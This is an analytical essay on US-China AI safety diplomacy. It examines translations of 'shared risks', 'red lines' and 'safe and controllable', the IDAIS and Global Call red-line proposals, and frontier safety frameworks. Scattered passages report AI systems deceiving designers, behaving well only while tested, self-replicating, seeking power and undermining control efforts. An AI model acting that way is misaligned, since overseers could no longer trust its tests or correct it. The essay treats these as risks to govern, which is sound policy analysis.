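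Even so, the two governments are closer on development than they sound. A Chinese diplomat could agree with Kratsios that too much attention to safety leaves poor countries behind. Wording that mentions AI's benefits alongside its risks probably suits both governments, as long as nobody takes "development" to include a right to American chips.

China's Action Plan of July 2025 avoids naming the United States or any other country, as Just Security observes, and calls for a "widely recognized safety governance framework". An American could accept that phrase on its own. But on the day Beijing announced the plan, China's premier also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. An American reader therefore has good reason to ask whether the framework would be drafted there.

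America's AI Action Plan states the same ambition more openly. The administration wants to turn its technical lead into "an enduring global alliance" that uses American hardware, models and standards. Neither government is likely to adopt a phrase tied to the other's institution.

### Why former officials want to talk anyway

Some American officials with long experience of China think these suspicions are a poor reason to avoid talks. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a form of "self-preservation". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her argument that talking shows Americans where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. She asked how Washington would understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", if it cut itself off.

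This argument is a strong answer to Americans who think that talking helps only Beijing, but it would also confirm a suspicious Chinese official's belief that safety talks are a way of gathering intelligence. A government that agrees to a safety phrase has to defend it at home, and its best argument there may be one it wouldn't want the other side to hear.

But the argument works in both directions, because Chinese officials can also learn from the questions Americans ask and the incidents they report. Talks that give both sides some intelligence may last longer than talks that depend on goodwill, as long as neither side has to reveal how its best models work.

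### Who gains from "shared risks"

Bessent had changed tone by September 16, 2026, three months after calling China's progress the biggest risk. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes a statement in which he said the United States was open to talks on "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". But the statement began, "The United States remains the leader in AI."

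Bessent may have needed to reassure Americans about their lead over China to make discussing risks acceptable in Washington. Both governments had rejected American companies' calls to slow down, Washington by citing the race with China and Beijing by warning against "fear-mongering".

Xiao used the phrase "shared risks" in May, before Bessent did, when asking Washington to leave room for practical cooperation. Scholars and diplomats have long used it on other subjects, and nothing suggests that Bessent took it from Xiao. But a Tsinghua scholar and an American Treasury secretary each used it for their own purposes, which is at least slight evidence that the phrase can serve both sides.

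The phrase "shared risks" does not by itself rank either country or require either to stop. It also excludes the accusations each side most wants to make, since neither China getting ahead nor an American ban on chip sales is a shared risk. It covers the kind of danger Xiao describes, such as small groups using AI to make biological weapons, or an AI-enabled cyber incident that one government mistakes for an attack.

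The phrase "shared risk" is less helpful in deciding who causes a risk, because both countries can be exposed to it without agreeing to share the blame or the burden. Bessent expected the talks to cover both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. China's leading models are often open-weight, so an American could call weapons misuse a shared risk and mean that Chinese developers should stop releasing open-weight models. A Chinese official could answer that the main danger comes from the most capable models, which are American.

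Chinese translators would have to deal with that difference. *Gongtong fengxian* (共同风险) means risks that both sides face, while *fengxian gongdan* (风险共担), a common business phrase, means that partners bear the risk together, including the losses. The first is the safer translation, and adding "risks that either country could suffer, whoever built the system" would leave little room for misreading.

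The word "shared" echoes Xi's foreign policy slogan, which is officially translated as "a community with a shared future". In 2018 the United States cast the only vote against a Chinese resolution at the UN Human Rights Council that contained a version of the slogan, and complained that Beijing was writing its leader's thoughts into the language of human rights. "Shared future" would still carry that association, but "shared risks" is probably ordinary enough to avoid it, especially now that an American Treasury secretary has used the phrase.

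These arguments depend on guesses about how people react to words. Wong and Fedasiuk, RAND and Xiao each predict what governments will do with safety cooperation, but none cites a survey or experiment on how officials or the public in either country respond to particular phrases. Bessent's two statements don't isolate the effect of wording either, because the audience and the diplomatic calendar also changed.

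A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who proposes it. Researchers could describe the same agreement, such as a promise to report AI systems that escape from testing, to three randomly chosen groups. One group would read that it promotes "AI safety", another that it supports "global AI governance", and the third that it reduces "shared risks". Researchers would tell half of each group that China had proposed the wording, and the other half that the United States had. If support changed more with the proposer than with the phrase, negotiators could spend less time on wording and more on who introduces the text.

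## The case for agreeing on red lines instead of general terms

Some scientists and campaigners would rather list what AI must never do than try to replace the word "safety". A government that promises "safe AI" could mean almost anything. If it promises that its companies won't release a model that can copy itself onto other people's computers, that promise is about as clear in Chinese as in English.

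A list of prohibitions avoids several problems with *anquan*. Nobody has to decide whether the word covers accidents, attacks or criticism of the Communist Party, because the list doesn't include chatbots that contradict Beijing on Taiwan. Chinese regulators can keep testing chatbots for socialist values while American regulators ignore the subject. A prohibition also applies no matter who built the system, so a government can accept it without admitting that it is behind.

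The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025, describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". The Brookings and Tsinghua glossary teams deliberately avoided looking for a common denominator. A glossary is most useful where two governments differ, while a list of red lines works only where they already want to prevent the same thing.

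### The Beijing statement

The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines and published them in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The first red line forbids AI systems that can copy or upgrade themselves, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without people's explicit "approval and assistance". Read literally, this requires people to help as well as approve, so a company would cross the line if it told an AI agent to design its successor and then left it to work alone.

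The second red line prohibits actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence. An agent that rents extra computers to finish a job on time has gained a little power, and the signatories didn't explain how much would be undue.

The third red line is that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. China and the United States belong to both conventions, and the Chinese and English texts of each are equally authentic, so negotiators already have official wording in both languages. But the drafters wanted to restrain states, and they set no rule for how much a chatbot may explain.

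The fourth red line is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It would probably not cover a criminal who directs an AI system at every step.

The last red line, on deception, prohibits any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four. Those four depend on this one, because a test shows little if the system can recognize it and behave well until it is over.

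Most of the five red lines forbid an ability, which a developer can check for before release, but the one on power seeking forbids conduct, which a developer may not see until the system is in use.

The signatories wanted developers to show that their systems would stay within the lines, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They asked governments to register large models and training runs. They also proposed that a country have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. The red lines favor neither side much, but the market-access proposal would alarm both. A Chinese official could see it as a new kind of trade sanction, and Kratsios would see it as the global governance he rejects.

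AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, while the organizers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, shows 25. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue, also signed, as did Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Neither Zhang nor Li had previously expressed major concern about frontier AI, and their signatures did not commit their companies to anything. The website shows nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google among the Beijing signatories, a notable gap in a statement about the most advanced systems.

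The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. The organizers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but didn't name them. Not all the signatories supported every detail of the statement. It called for developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but Zhang Hongjiang, who signed it, suggested 10 or 15 percent at an event that same month.

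The English version's title mentions "red lines", but the Chinese title, 北京AI安全国际共识, means "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", as AI Safety in China points out. So Chinese readers saw the ambiguous word *anquan* in the title and no mention of red lines. The organizers may have thought that "consensus" sounded more diplomatic, or that in Beijing it is for the state to draw red lines. The sentence they quoted in both languages differs only slightly. The English version calls on humanity to "coordinate", while the Chinese uses *hezuo* (合作), "cooperate", which is more common in Chinese diplomacy.

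### How the scientists moved toward thresholds

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the group's September 2024 meeting in Venice, says frontier developers must show their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. National authorities would be responsible for checking, and an international body could later set standards for verification.

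In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate them. They also wrote that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". If they were right, AI was at least approaching the red line on deception 16 months after they drew it. The organizers highlight that warning on the English version of the website, but on the Chinese version they highlight a calmer phrase about keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control for human well-being.

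The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the resulting statement in both languages, and the term "red line" appears in neither version. The scientists asked states, particularly the United States and China, to recognize a "common threat" from the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They also wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for cyber capabilities. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay the release.

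The scientists didn't explain why they dropped the phrase. One reason may be that the London statement is mostly about "non-state actors", the same people Bessent wanted to keep away from the models. Two rival governments can probably agree more easily to stop terrorists than to restrain their own laboratories. A threshold that delays a release is also less absolute than a red line, since the developer can release the model after fixing the problem.

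The thresholds still wouldn't affect both countries equally. American companies would probably reach them first, but the scientists considered delays especially important for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Those delays would affect China's leading developers more.

The group's official Chinese translation differs from the English in ways that could matter in a treaty. It renders "leading AI jurisdictions" as *zhuyao* (主要), or "main," jurisdictions, which is probably an improvement because it drops the hint of a ranking. It also changes "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

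The definition of a non-state actor changed too. The English version includes any non-governmental entity with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese version covers actors "not authorized by a government" (未经政府授权). A private company that hacks foreign networks under a government contract fits the English definition but not the Chinese one. American officials have accused Chinese contractors of doing this, so the two governments could promise to act against non-state hackers and then disagree about whether the promise covers some of the first cases.

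### The Global Call and its 2026 deadline

The Global Call began during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. They asked governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed. Chinese signatories include Yao, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. This time employees of leading American companies also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The organizers list another signatory, Audrey Tang, as "Taiwan's Cyber Ambassador". China's foreign ministry almost certainly could not sign alongside that title, even though Chinese professors could.

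The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list of red lines, but its examples include several from Beijing, along with lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, harm to children and AI that pretends to be human. More people can support such a broad campaign, but governments would have more to argue about.

The organizers also changed the wording of some Beijing red lines. Their example on self-replication and self-improvement requires "explicit human authorization" but drops the requirement for human assistance, so a company could authorize an AI system to improve itself without human help. The Beijing signatories opposed any system capable of cyberattacks, while the campaign's example prohibits the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Both changes make the red lines easier to accept now that AI can do more, but they also permit things the scientists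 wanted to rule out in 2024.

The organizers hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and that the UN's July dialogue in Geneva would produce a clear list. They hoped a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement would then open treaty talks by the end of the year. By about mid-2026, they had held six workshops and engaged diplomats from more than 20 countries. The same six hazards, including help with weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, came up at every workshop. This overlap is mildly encouraging, though people who attend such workshops are likely to have similar fears.

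The organizers reported no agreement among governments on a list. They counted US Vice President Vance among the leaders who had voiced support for binding international guardrails, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the administration's opposition to global governance. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents, but they announced no AI behavior that both would prohibit. With only weeks left in 2026, an international agreement by the end of the year looks very unlikely.

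### From a forbidden outcome to a test

Nobody can test a model for "no AI-assisted epidemics". A tester has to work backward from the forbidden outcome to something measurable.

Suppose the outcome is an attacker using AI to cause an outbreak. The dangerous capability might be guiding a person without laboratory training through steps that normally require an expert. The tester then needs a task that reveals this capability, a result that counts as too dangerous, and a rule for what the developer must do in response. Two governments could agree on the outcome and still disagree about the capability, the task, the result that counts as too dangerous, or the rule.

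Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI tried to fill in these steps in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe the framework in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protections and oversight before going further. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. Developers are supposed to predict a model's capabilities before building it, test the model before release and monitor it afterward.

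One of the framework's biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give meaningful help that would enable a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may release a model at this level once it judges the safeguards sufficient. A "Critical" model, which could for example help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, needs safeguards even during development.

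If a new model answers the WMDP-Bio questions better than most experts, the Shanghai framework counts the result as evidence about the red line, because it includes the test for that purpose. OpenAI would learn less from the score, since someone with all the right answers could still fail in the laboratory. The score would be a reason to run more tests, but probably not enough for a "High" rating by itself.

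Suppose the developer then recruits volunteers with little laboratory training and gives half of them the model and the other half only the internet. If the first group does far better at the steps needed to make a known pathogen, the result would probably trigger both frameworks, because the model would have lowered a barrier and given novices meaningful help.

The model would have crossed a red line in Shanghai, but in San Francisco it would have a "High" rating and could go on sale with safeguards. If both governments had promised to "respect biological red lines", their officials could look at the same trial results and disagree about whether the promise allowed the release. The shared text would need to state which people the trial compares, how large a difference is too large, and what the developer must do next.

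American companies' ratings don't match each other well either. The Global Call's organizers note that in 2025 Anthropic rated its newest models' potential for biological misuse as medium, while OpenAI rated its own models' as high. The difference may be due to the models or to the rating scales.

The frameworks also have different legal standing. Zhang and colleagues explain that since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, though each company designs its own. The Shanghai framework is a voluntary model for others to adopt. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such policies mandatory and argue that they would fit into the prevention and monitoring stages of China's existing emergency system. If Beijing made them mandatory, negotiators could compare thresholds that companies on both sides had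 to observe.

### What "red line" means to Chinese and American listeners

In Chinese domestic policy, a *hongxian* (red line) is often a number. The most familiar one requires the country to keep at least 1.8 billion *mu* of farmland, about 120 million hectares, and local officials are responsible for protecting their share. Some have met their targets by building on good fields and counting poor land as a replacement. AI developers can cheat similarly by training a model to pass a test without making it less dangerous. Still, a Chinese official who thinks of farmland will expect a red line to be a limit that the state sets, measures and punishes people for crossing.

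In diplomacy, "red line" is more often a warning to foreigners. Xi told Biden in 2022 that Taiwan was the first red line that must not be crossed in relations between the two countries. In Lima in November 2024, Xi named four red lines, including China's "development right". So a Chinese diplomat could hear an American proposal for AI red lines as an attempt to limit the development that Xi had told Americans not to challenge. That may be why Yuyuantantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, insisted that all participants draw any limits on AI together.

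Chinese writers also use other images for restraint. Huanqiu, a state-run news site, wrote in 2025 that the Beijing statement had called on the industry to put a *jinguzhou* (紧箍咒) on AI. In the novel *Journey to the West*, this is the spell that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head when he misbehaves. He is powerful and useful, and the spell lets his master control him. The image is closer to what the scientists wanted than a border is, but most Americans would not recognize the reference.

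Xue Lan, who signed the Beijing statement, has spoken of "bottom lines" on safety. Xue thinks countries could share rules on these, as they do in civil aviation, and each handle ordinary risks on their own. The usual Chinese word, *dixian* (底线), suggests a minimum that everyone must maintain and sounds less like a threat than "red line." The English translation works less well because an American may take it to mean company profits or a negotiator's final offer.

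The phrase "red line" reminds many Americans of Syria. In 2012 President Obama said that using chemical weapons there would cross a red line. A year later the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin. Obama asked Congress to approve a military strike but then accepted a deal under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons. His defenders point out that the deal removed a large stockpile without a war. But in Washington "red line" still suggests a threat that the speaker was unwilling to carry out, so a politician who proposes red lines for AI should expect someone to ask what happens when a country crosses one.

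The term "red lines" also has a newer association with a Pentagon contract. According to the Global Call's organizers, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of War in early 2026 and would not drop two limits from it, one on domestic mass surveillance and the other on fully autonomous weapons. The organizers present this as progress, but an official in that department might remember it as a supplier telling the government what it could do with a product.

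Neither country's most familiar use of "red line" describes a limit that two equals set together. The phrase probably does little harm at a scientific meeting, where people have time to explain it. In a government text, "neither side will permit" followed by the forbidden act would be clearer and easy to translate.

### Vague words, old thresholds and hidden models

Skeptics can object that red lines tend to be vague exactly where governments disagree. In the Beijing statement, words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave the difficult decisions to others. The Global Call's organizers cite a 2021 UNESCO recommendation that calls for prohibiting AI in social scoring and mass surveillance. All 193 member states adopted it, including China, whose government evidently doesn't think the prohibition applies to its enormous network of surveillance cameras.

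People don't agree on whether red lines apply to risks, AI abilities or uses of AI. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the head of Concordia AI defined red lines as risks that "may be intolerable to the international community". The Beijing signatories mostly listed abilities, and the Global Call's organizers include uses. One official could therefore propose banning a type of model, and another could agree while thinking the ban covered only a type of use.

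Supporters can reply that this vagueness is easier to fix than the vagueness of "safety". A laboratory trial could help clarify what "substantially" means in a sentence about biological weapons, but no trial can settle what *anquan* means. Negotiators could also start with one hazard and leave surveillance out, though human rights groups would object to the omission.

Thresholds become outdated quickly. In 2024 the Beijing signatories hoped to write tests before there was a meaningful risk that AI would cross their lines. Two years later in London, the scientists wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They also cited controlled studies in which AI helped people with virology protocols substantially more than the internet alone did. That is at least close to the third Beijing line. Governments that sign a red line after AI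 has crossed it would have to withdraw existing models or redefine the line.

Yi Zeng, who signed the Beijing statement, considers a harder case in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, in which systems could evolve to change their own goals or to cheat people without anyone noticing. A tester who knew only such a system's original goals might look for the wrong behavior.

Negotiators can partly solve the problem by planning ahead. Zhang and colleagues describe a European code of practice that asks developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and to estimate when one will. China and the United States could do the same, and revise their tests every year without changing the outcome they forbid. This works better for weapons than for Zeng's case, because with weapons the testers know what to look for.

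Verification is the hardest problem. The Global Call's organizers cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons program. They also credit inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention with overseeing the destruction of every *declared* stockpile, but Syria joined that convention and declared its weapons in 2013, and its forces used sarin again in 2017.

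AI is in some ways easier to check. Americans can download China's leading open-weight models and test them without anyone's permission. Chinese laboratories can't download closed American models, and through a company's website they can test only the version with safeguards. Testing released models would therefore reveal more about China's AI than about America's, and Beijing would probably ask for closer access in return.

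Even that would cover only released models. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities, according to Zhang and colleagues, but has not published the results. An AI system that can copy or improve itself would probably first do so inside the company that built it, where a foreign government could learn of it only from the company, that company's government or a spy.

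## "Safe and controllable": control by people or by the nation

In November 2025, Li Mingzheng, China's vice-minister of justice, told an internet conference that AI must develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable manner" (China Daily, 2025). Chinese officials use this wording constantly, often in the shorter form *anquan kekong* (安全可控). People who think Chinese and American risk language is converging take it to express a fear of runaway AI, while skeptics take it to express a wish to be free of foreign technology. Many American companies are likely to agree with the skeptics, because they learned the phrase from rules on what Chinese banks could buy.

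"Controllable" can mean that a nation controls the technology or that people control the machine. A Chinese model that runs on Chinese chips but ignores orders to stop would meet only the first definition. An American model that always stops when its user tells it to would meet only the second if its developer could withdraw it from China at any time.

### What the bank regulator wanted

In September 2014 China's banking regulator and three other agencies issued opinions telling banks to adopt *anquan kekong* information technology. Mondaq's *International IT Companies Face Continuing Headwinds in China* gives the opinions' full Chinese title, which includes the phrase. Most English speakers translated *anquan kekong* as "secure and controllable".

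According to KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), banks had to increase their use of "safe and controllable" technology by at least 15 percent a year from 2015 until it reached 75 percent in 2019, and spend at least 5 percent of their technology budgets on research into it. To qualify, a product had to meet the bank's security needs and let the bank control three risks: failing to understand its own systems, losing know-how or data to contractors, and being unable to get repairs or upgrades if a supplier stopped delivering.

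The bank was supposed to control its computers, and the threat was mostly the supplier. Nobody worried that a mainframe would pursue its own goals. Still, a bank that can't understand its mainframe is in a somewhat similar position to an AI developer that can't understand its model.

The regulator also had national aims. According to KPMG, core technologies were not to be "externally reliant", and the long-term policy was to speed up the use of domestic technology in banking. Banks had to report in their self-assessments which countries their equipment makers came from. A second circular, in December 2014, asked technology companies to make their core know-how available over time. Foreign companies could do this through joint ventures with Chinese ones.

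Foreign businesses objected, and President Obama raised the matter with Xi. The law firm BCLP warned that "secure and controllable" was "open to interpretation" and that suppliers would have to hand over the source code for most computing and networking equipment. Bitkom, a German industry association, predicted in its *Joint EU Industry Letter China Banking Regulation* that the 75 percent requirement would exclude almost all foreign companies from the market. Chen, Han and Zhang, lawyers at a Chinese firm, described a dispute over whether "independent control" meant buying Chinese. Some people thought a foreign manufacturer could qualify by sharing its intellectual property or opening a research center in China, but the regulator had set no criteria.

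The regulator soon retreated. In February 2015 it clarified that banks did not necessarily need to consider a product's nationality and said it would negotiate over source code. In April it suspended the rules, according to East & Partners' *CBRC May Delay Foreign Technology Rules* (2015), which called the same technology "safe and controllable".

That September, 18 business associations sent the regulator comments on its planned revision. In SIFMA's *Comments on CBRC Draft Regulations Affecting Technology Purchases* (2015), they supported "a secure operating environment for banks" but opposed forced disclosure of source code and requirements to use domestic technology, and they did not use the disputed phrase.

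In the *2016 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance*, the Office of the US Trade Representative listed "secure and controllable" policies among Chinese industrial policies and saw an "apparent long-term goal of replacing foreign ICT products and services". In November 2016 China promised that these policies would not "unnecessarily" limit foreign sales or impose conditions based on nationality, but the promise left Beijing to decide which limits were necessary.

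The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) concluded that foreign companies would lose out whether or not Beijing intended to exclude them. That is probably the fairest judgment, because the effect on sales is much easier to establish than the motive. The motive wasn't unique to China either. The Council on Foreign Relations (2015) noted that most government activity on technology supply chains was in the United States, and that India favored suppliers with Indian-made content. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) pointed out that Beijing dismissed foreign worries about the Chinese company Huawei as "lame excuse[s]" while Xi wanted to adopt foreign technology only if it was "controllable".

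### "Self-reliant and controllable"

The National Security Law of July 2015 extended the requirement from banks to the whole country. Bodeen (2015) reported that the law required core information technology, critical infrastructure and important data to be "secure and controllable" to protect China's sovereignty over its cyberspace, but contained no details on how to achieve this.

The law also puts *anquan kekong* next to a similar phrase, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "self-reliant and controllable". In Article 24, the state promises to speed up the development of *zizhu kekong* technologies, which DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) translates as "indigenous, controllable". In Article 25, the state promises the "security and controllability" (*anquan kekong*) of core networks, critical infrastructure and important data. The article lists hacking, harmful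 information and the theft of secrets among the threats.

*Zizhu kekong* is about where technology comes from and whether foreigners could cut it off or tamper with it, while *anquan kekong* is about whether the people who rely on a system can trust and manage it. A foreign product can in principle be *anquan kekong*, as the bank regulator conceded, but it can hardly be *zizhu kekong*. The two terms overlap in practice because buying Chinese products is one way to address concerns about foreign suppliers.

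*Zizhu* can also mislead translators. Chinese writers use it to describe both a country that doesn't depend on others and a machine that acts without people, as in "autonomous weapon". If a translator turned "self-reliant and controllable AI" into "autonomous and controllable AI", an American safety researcher might think a sentence about chip supplies was about controlling AI agents.

### A standard that names the controller

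The Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018) is a national standard for rating how *anquan kekong* an information technology product is. It is unusually clear that the product's user should be in control. Users have the right to control their data, their product and their choice of product. A supplier violates these rights if it takes data without authorization, manipulates the product over a network, or exploits the user's dependence by forcing updates or maliciously cutting off supply.

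This definition is about neither the nation nor humanity, but a supplier's nationality could still matter. Evaluators also rate whether the supplier can keep delivering, and an American company that might have to obey new export controls would presumably score lower on that criterion.

The definition can also conflict with AI safety. If an American developer discovered that its model had started deceiving people and remotely shut it down in a Chinese factory, the developer would call this keeping AI under control. Under the standard, the shutdown would violate the user's control of the product unless the factory had authorized it, and the word "controllable" doesn't specify which kind of control should come first.

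### How the phrase moved to AI

At first, Chinese writers used the phrase for AI much as it had been used for bank computers. In the white paper that DigiChina translated in 2019, CAICT called for the "secure and controllable development" of sensors, chips and basic algorithms, so that foreigners would no longer have a "stranglehold" on them. But CAICT also wanted to keep new technology's effects on industry and society within a "controllable range", where the threat is the technology itself.

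In June 2019 an expert committee set up under China's science ministry published eight principles for AI governance. One of them, *anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable"), called for AI systems that are more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, that resist interference, and that people can audit and supervise. It didn't mention foreign suppliers, but it also didn't specify who should have the final say. The same committee partly addressed this in its 2021 ethical norms, which give people the right to stop an AI system at any time.

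A research project published that year in a Chinese engineering journal combined both concerns in its title, which referred to the *anquan* and *zizhu kekong* development of AI. In *Development Strategy for the Core Software and Hardware of Artificial Intelligence*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2021) set goals for China's own AI hardware and software for 2025 and 2035. In the same issue, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who warned of an "intelligence explosion", attributed part of the danger from AGI to "the uncontrollability of autonomous consciousness" (自主意识的不可控性). The project's title thus uses *zizhu* and *kekong* to describe a national goal, while the paper on AGI warns of a machine that is *zizhu* but not *kekong*.

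Xi used both phrases at a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025. He called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable", according to China Daily. VOI's *President Xi Jinping Calls For Independence In AI Development* also quotes him as calling for an "independent, controllable, collaborative" system of AI hardware and software, where "independent, controllable" corresponds to *zizhu kekong*. He applied one phrase to AI and the other to its chips and basic software, so party leaders evidently don't treat them as synonyms.

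The controller in Xi's sentence is most likely the Chinese state, since monitoring and emergency response are things a government does. The state could use the same tools against an escaped model or a political rumor, so Xi's wording doesn't prove he was thinking of runaway AI.

Readers of English translations can easily miss these distinctions. CSET (2025) translated a third phrase from that meeting, *zili ziqiang* (自立自强), as "self-reliant". In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, several specialists used their own translations, and the editor added footnotes where the differences seemed important.

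The fear of runaway AI is much clearer in commentary on Framework 2.0, from September 2025. Hong Yanqing, the cybersecurity professor, explained that its new principle was meant to keep AI's evolution safe, reliable and controllable. By Jiang's account, he added that this meant guarding against runaway risks to human survival and keeping AI firmly under human control. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in a state-run science newspaper, refers more loosely to a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI ecosystem". An ecosystem can include chip suppliers, so "controllable" could again mean controlled by the nation.

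Chinese laboratories also use the phrase in a technical sense. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes testers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory asking models about a nonexistent "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa to see whether they would accept the false premise. The laboratory wants safety and performance to improve at the same rate, and its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that developers should build safety in from the start. According to the article, this work helps AI move toward "intrinsically safe and controllable development". The threats the article mentions are false outputs, data leaks and misuse.

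Li Qiang's January 2026 entry on loss of control in the Tsinghua CISS glossary starts from the ordinary Chinese meaning of "control", which is to steer and master something so that it stays within bounds. Chinese leaders can also express concern about loss of control clearly, as Xi did in July with the phrase "under human control", so *anquan kekong* by itself is weaker evidence of that concern.

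| Text | Who should control | What | Against which threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rules, 2014 | The bank | Its computer systems | Suppliers that withhold know-how or stop deliveries |
| National Security Law, 2015 | The state | Core networks, infrastructure and data | Attacks, stolen secrets, harmful information |
| Product standard, 2018 | The user | Data, product and choice of product | Suppliers that take data, manipulate products or cut them off |
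| AI governance principles, 2019 | Not named | AI systems | Opaque systems and interference |
| Xi's speech, 2025 | Probably the state | AI | Risks in general |
| Hong on Framework 2.0, 2025 | People | AI's evolution | Runaway AI that threatens human survival |
| Li's glossary entry, 2026 | People | AI systems | Systems that people can't manage or that don't do what people intended |

The best clue to the meaning of "safe and controllable" is what is to be controlled. The threat is usually the supplier if the phrase refers to technology an organization has bought, and usually the AI itself if it refers to how AI may evolve. Leaders' speeches are the hardest to interpret because leaders tend not to specify who should have control, and diplomats are most likely to borrow from these speeches.

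### One sentence in three translations

Suppose the two governments agree on a Chinese sentence, 双方确保关键基础设施中的人工智能系统安全可控. It could have any of these English versions:

- *Both sides will ensure that AI systems in critical infrastructure are safe and controllable.*
- *Both sides will ensure that AI systems in critical infrastructure are secure and controllable.*
- *Both sides will ensure that AI systems in critical infrastructure are safe and under human control.*

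An American procurement lawyer would recognize "secure and controllable" from the bank rules. The lawyer would ask who certifies the systems and whether the supplier must disclose source code, then warn clients that Beijing could cite an American signature when excluding their products from Chinese power plants. "Safe and controllable" sounds milder, but the Chinese text would contain the same four characters. "Safe and under human control" would cause much less worry, because an American product can meet that condition as easily as a Chinese one.

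An AI safety researcher would like "safe and under human control" best, and would ask whether operators could still stop a system that resisted. The researcher might take "safe and controllable" to mean nearly the same thing, but would probably associate "secure and controllable" with hackers and stolen models.

A Chinese official who read only the Chinese sentence would see a routine commitment that could cover accidents, attacks, forbidden content and unreliable suppliers. The official might accept "under human control", since Xi uses that phrase, but could reasonably complain that the translation left out supplier reliability. If new American export controls then stopped repairs to an AI system in a Chinese power grid, the official might say that Washington had broken its promise, and the safety researcher would not understand why.

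### The nearest American words

President Biden's 2023 executive order used "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title. "Safe" and "secure" cover both meanings of *anquan*, but "trustworthy" takes the place of "controllable." People can trust a system because they never expect to have to stop it, but the system must be controllable for them to stop it if that trust turns out to be mistaken.

"Reliable" is easy to translate, but Xi's longer phrase already includes it as *kekao* (可靠), next to "controllable". "Steerable", a word AI companies like, suggests that a system follows directions, but such a system may still lack a way to be stopped. The Pentagon's "governable" is closer to the safety meaning of *kekong* because it includes the ability to stop the system.

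There seems to be no well-known case of a serving American official praising AI as "controllable". The US Trade Representative used the word in quotation marks, in the name of a trade barrier. American documents use the noun more favorably. America's AI Action Plan calls for work on "AI control systems", and the American glossary treats "AI controllability" as desirable. So the adjective isn't taboo in Washington. But the AI talks grew out of trade consultations, and American trade officials are the most likely to remember the bank rules.

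### What would settle the matter

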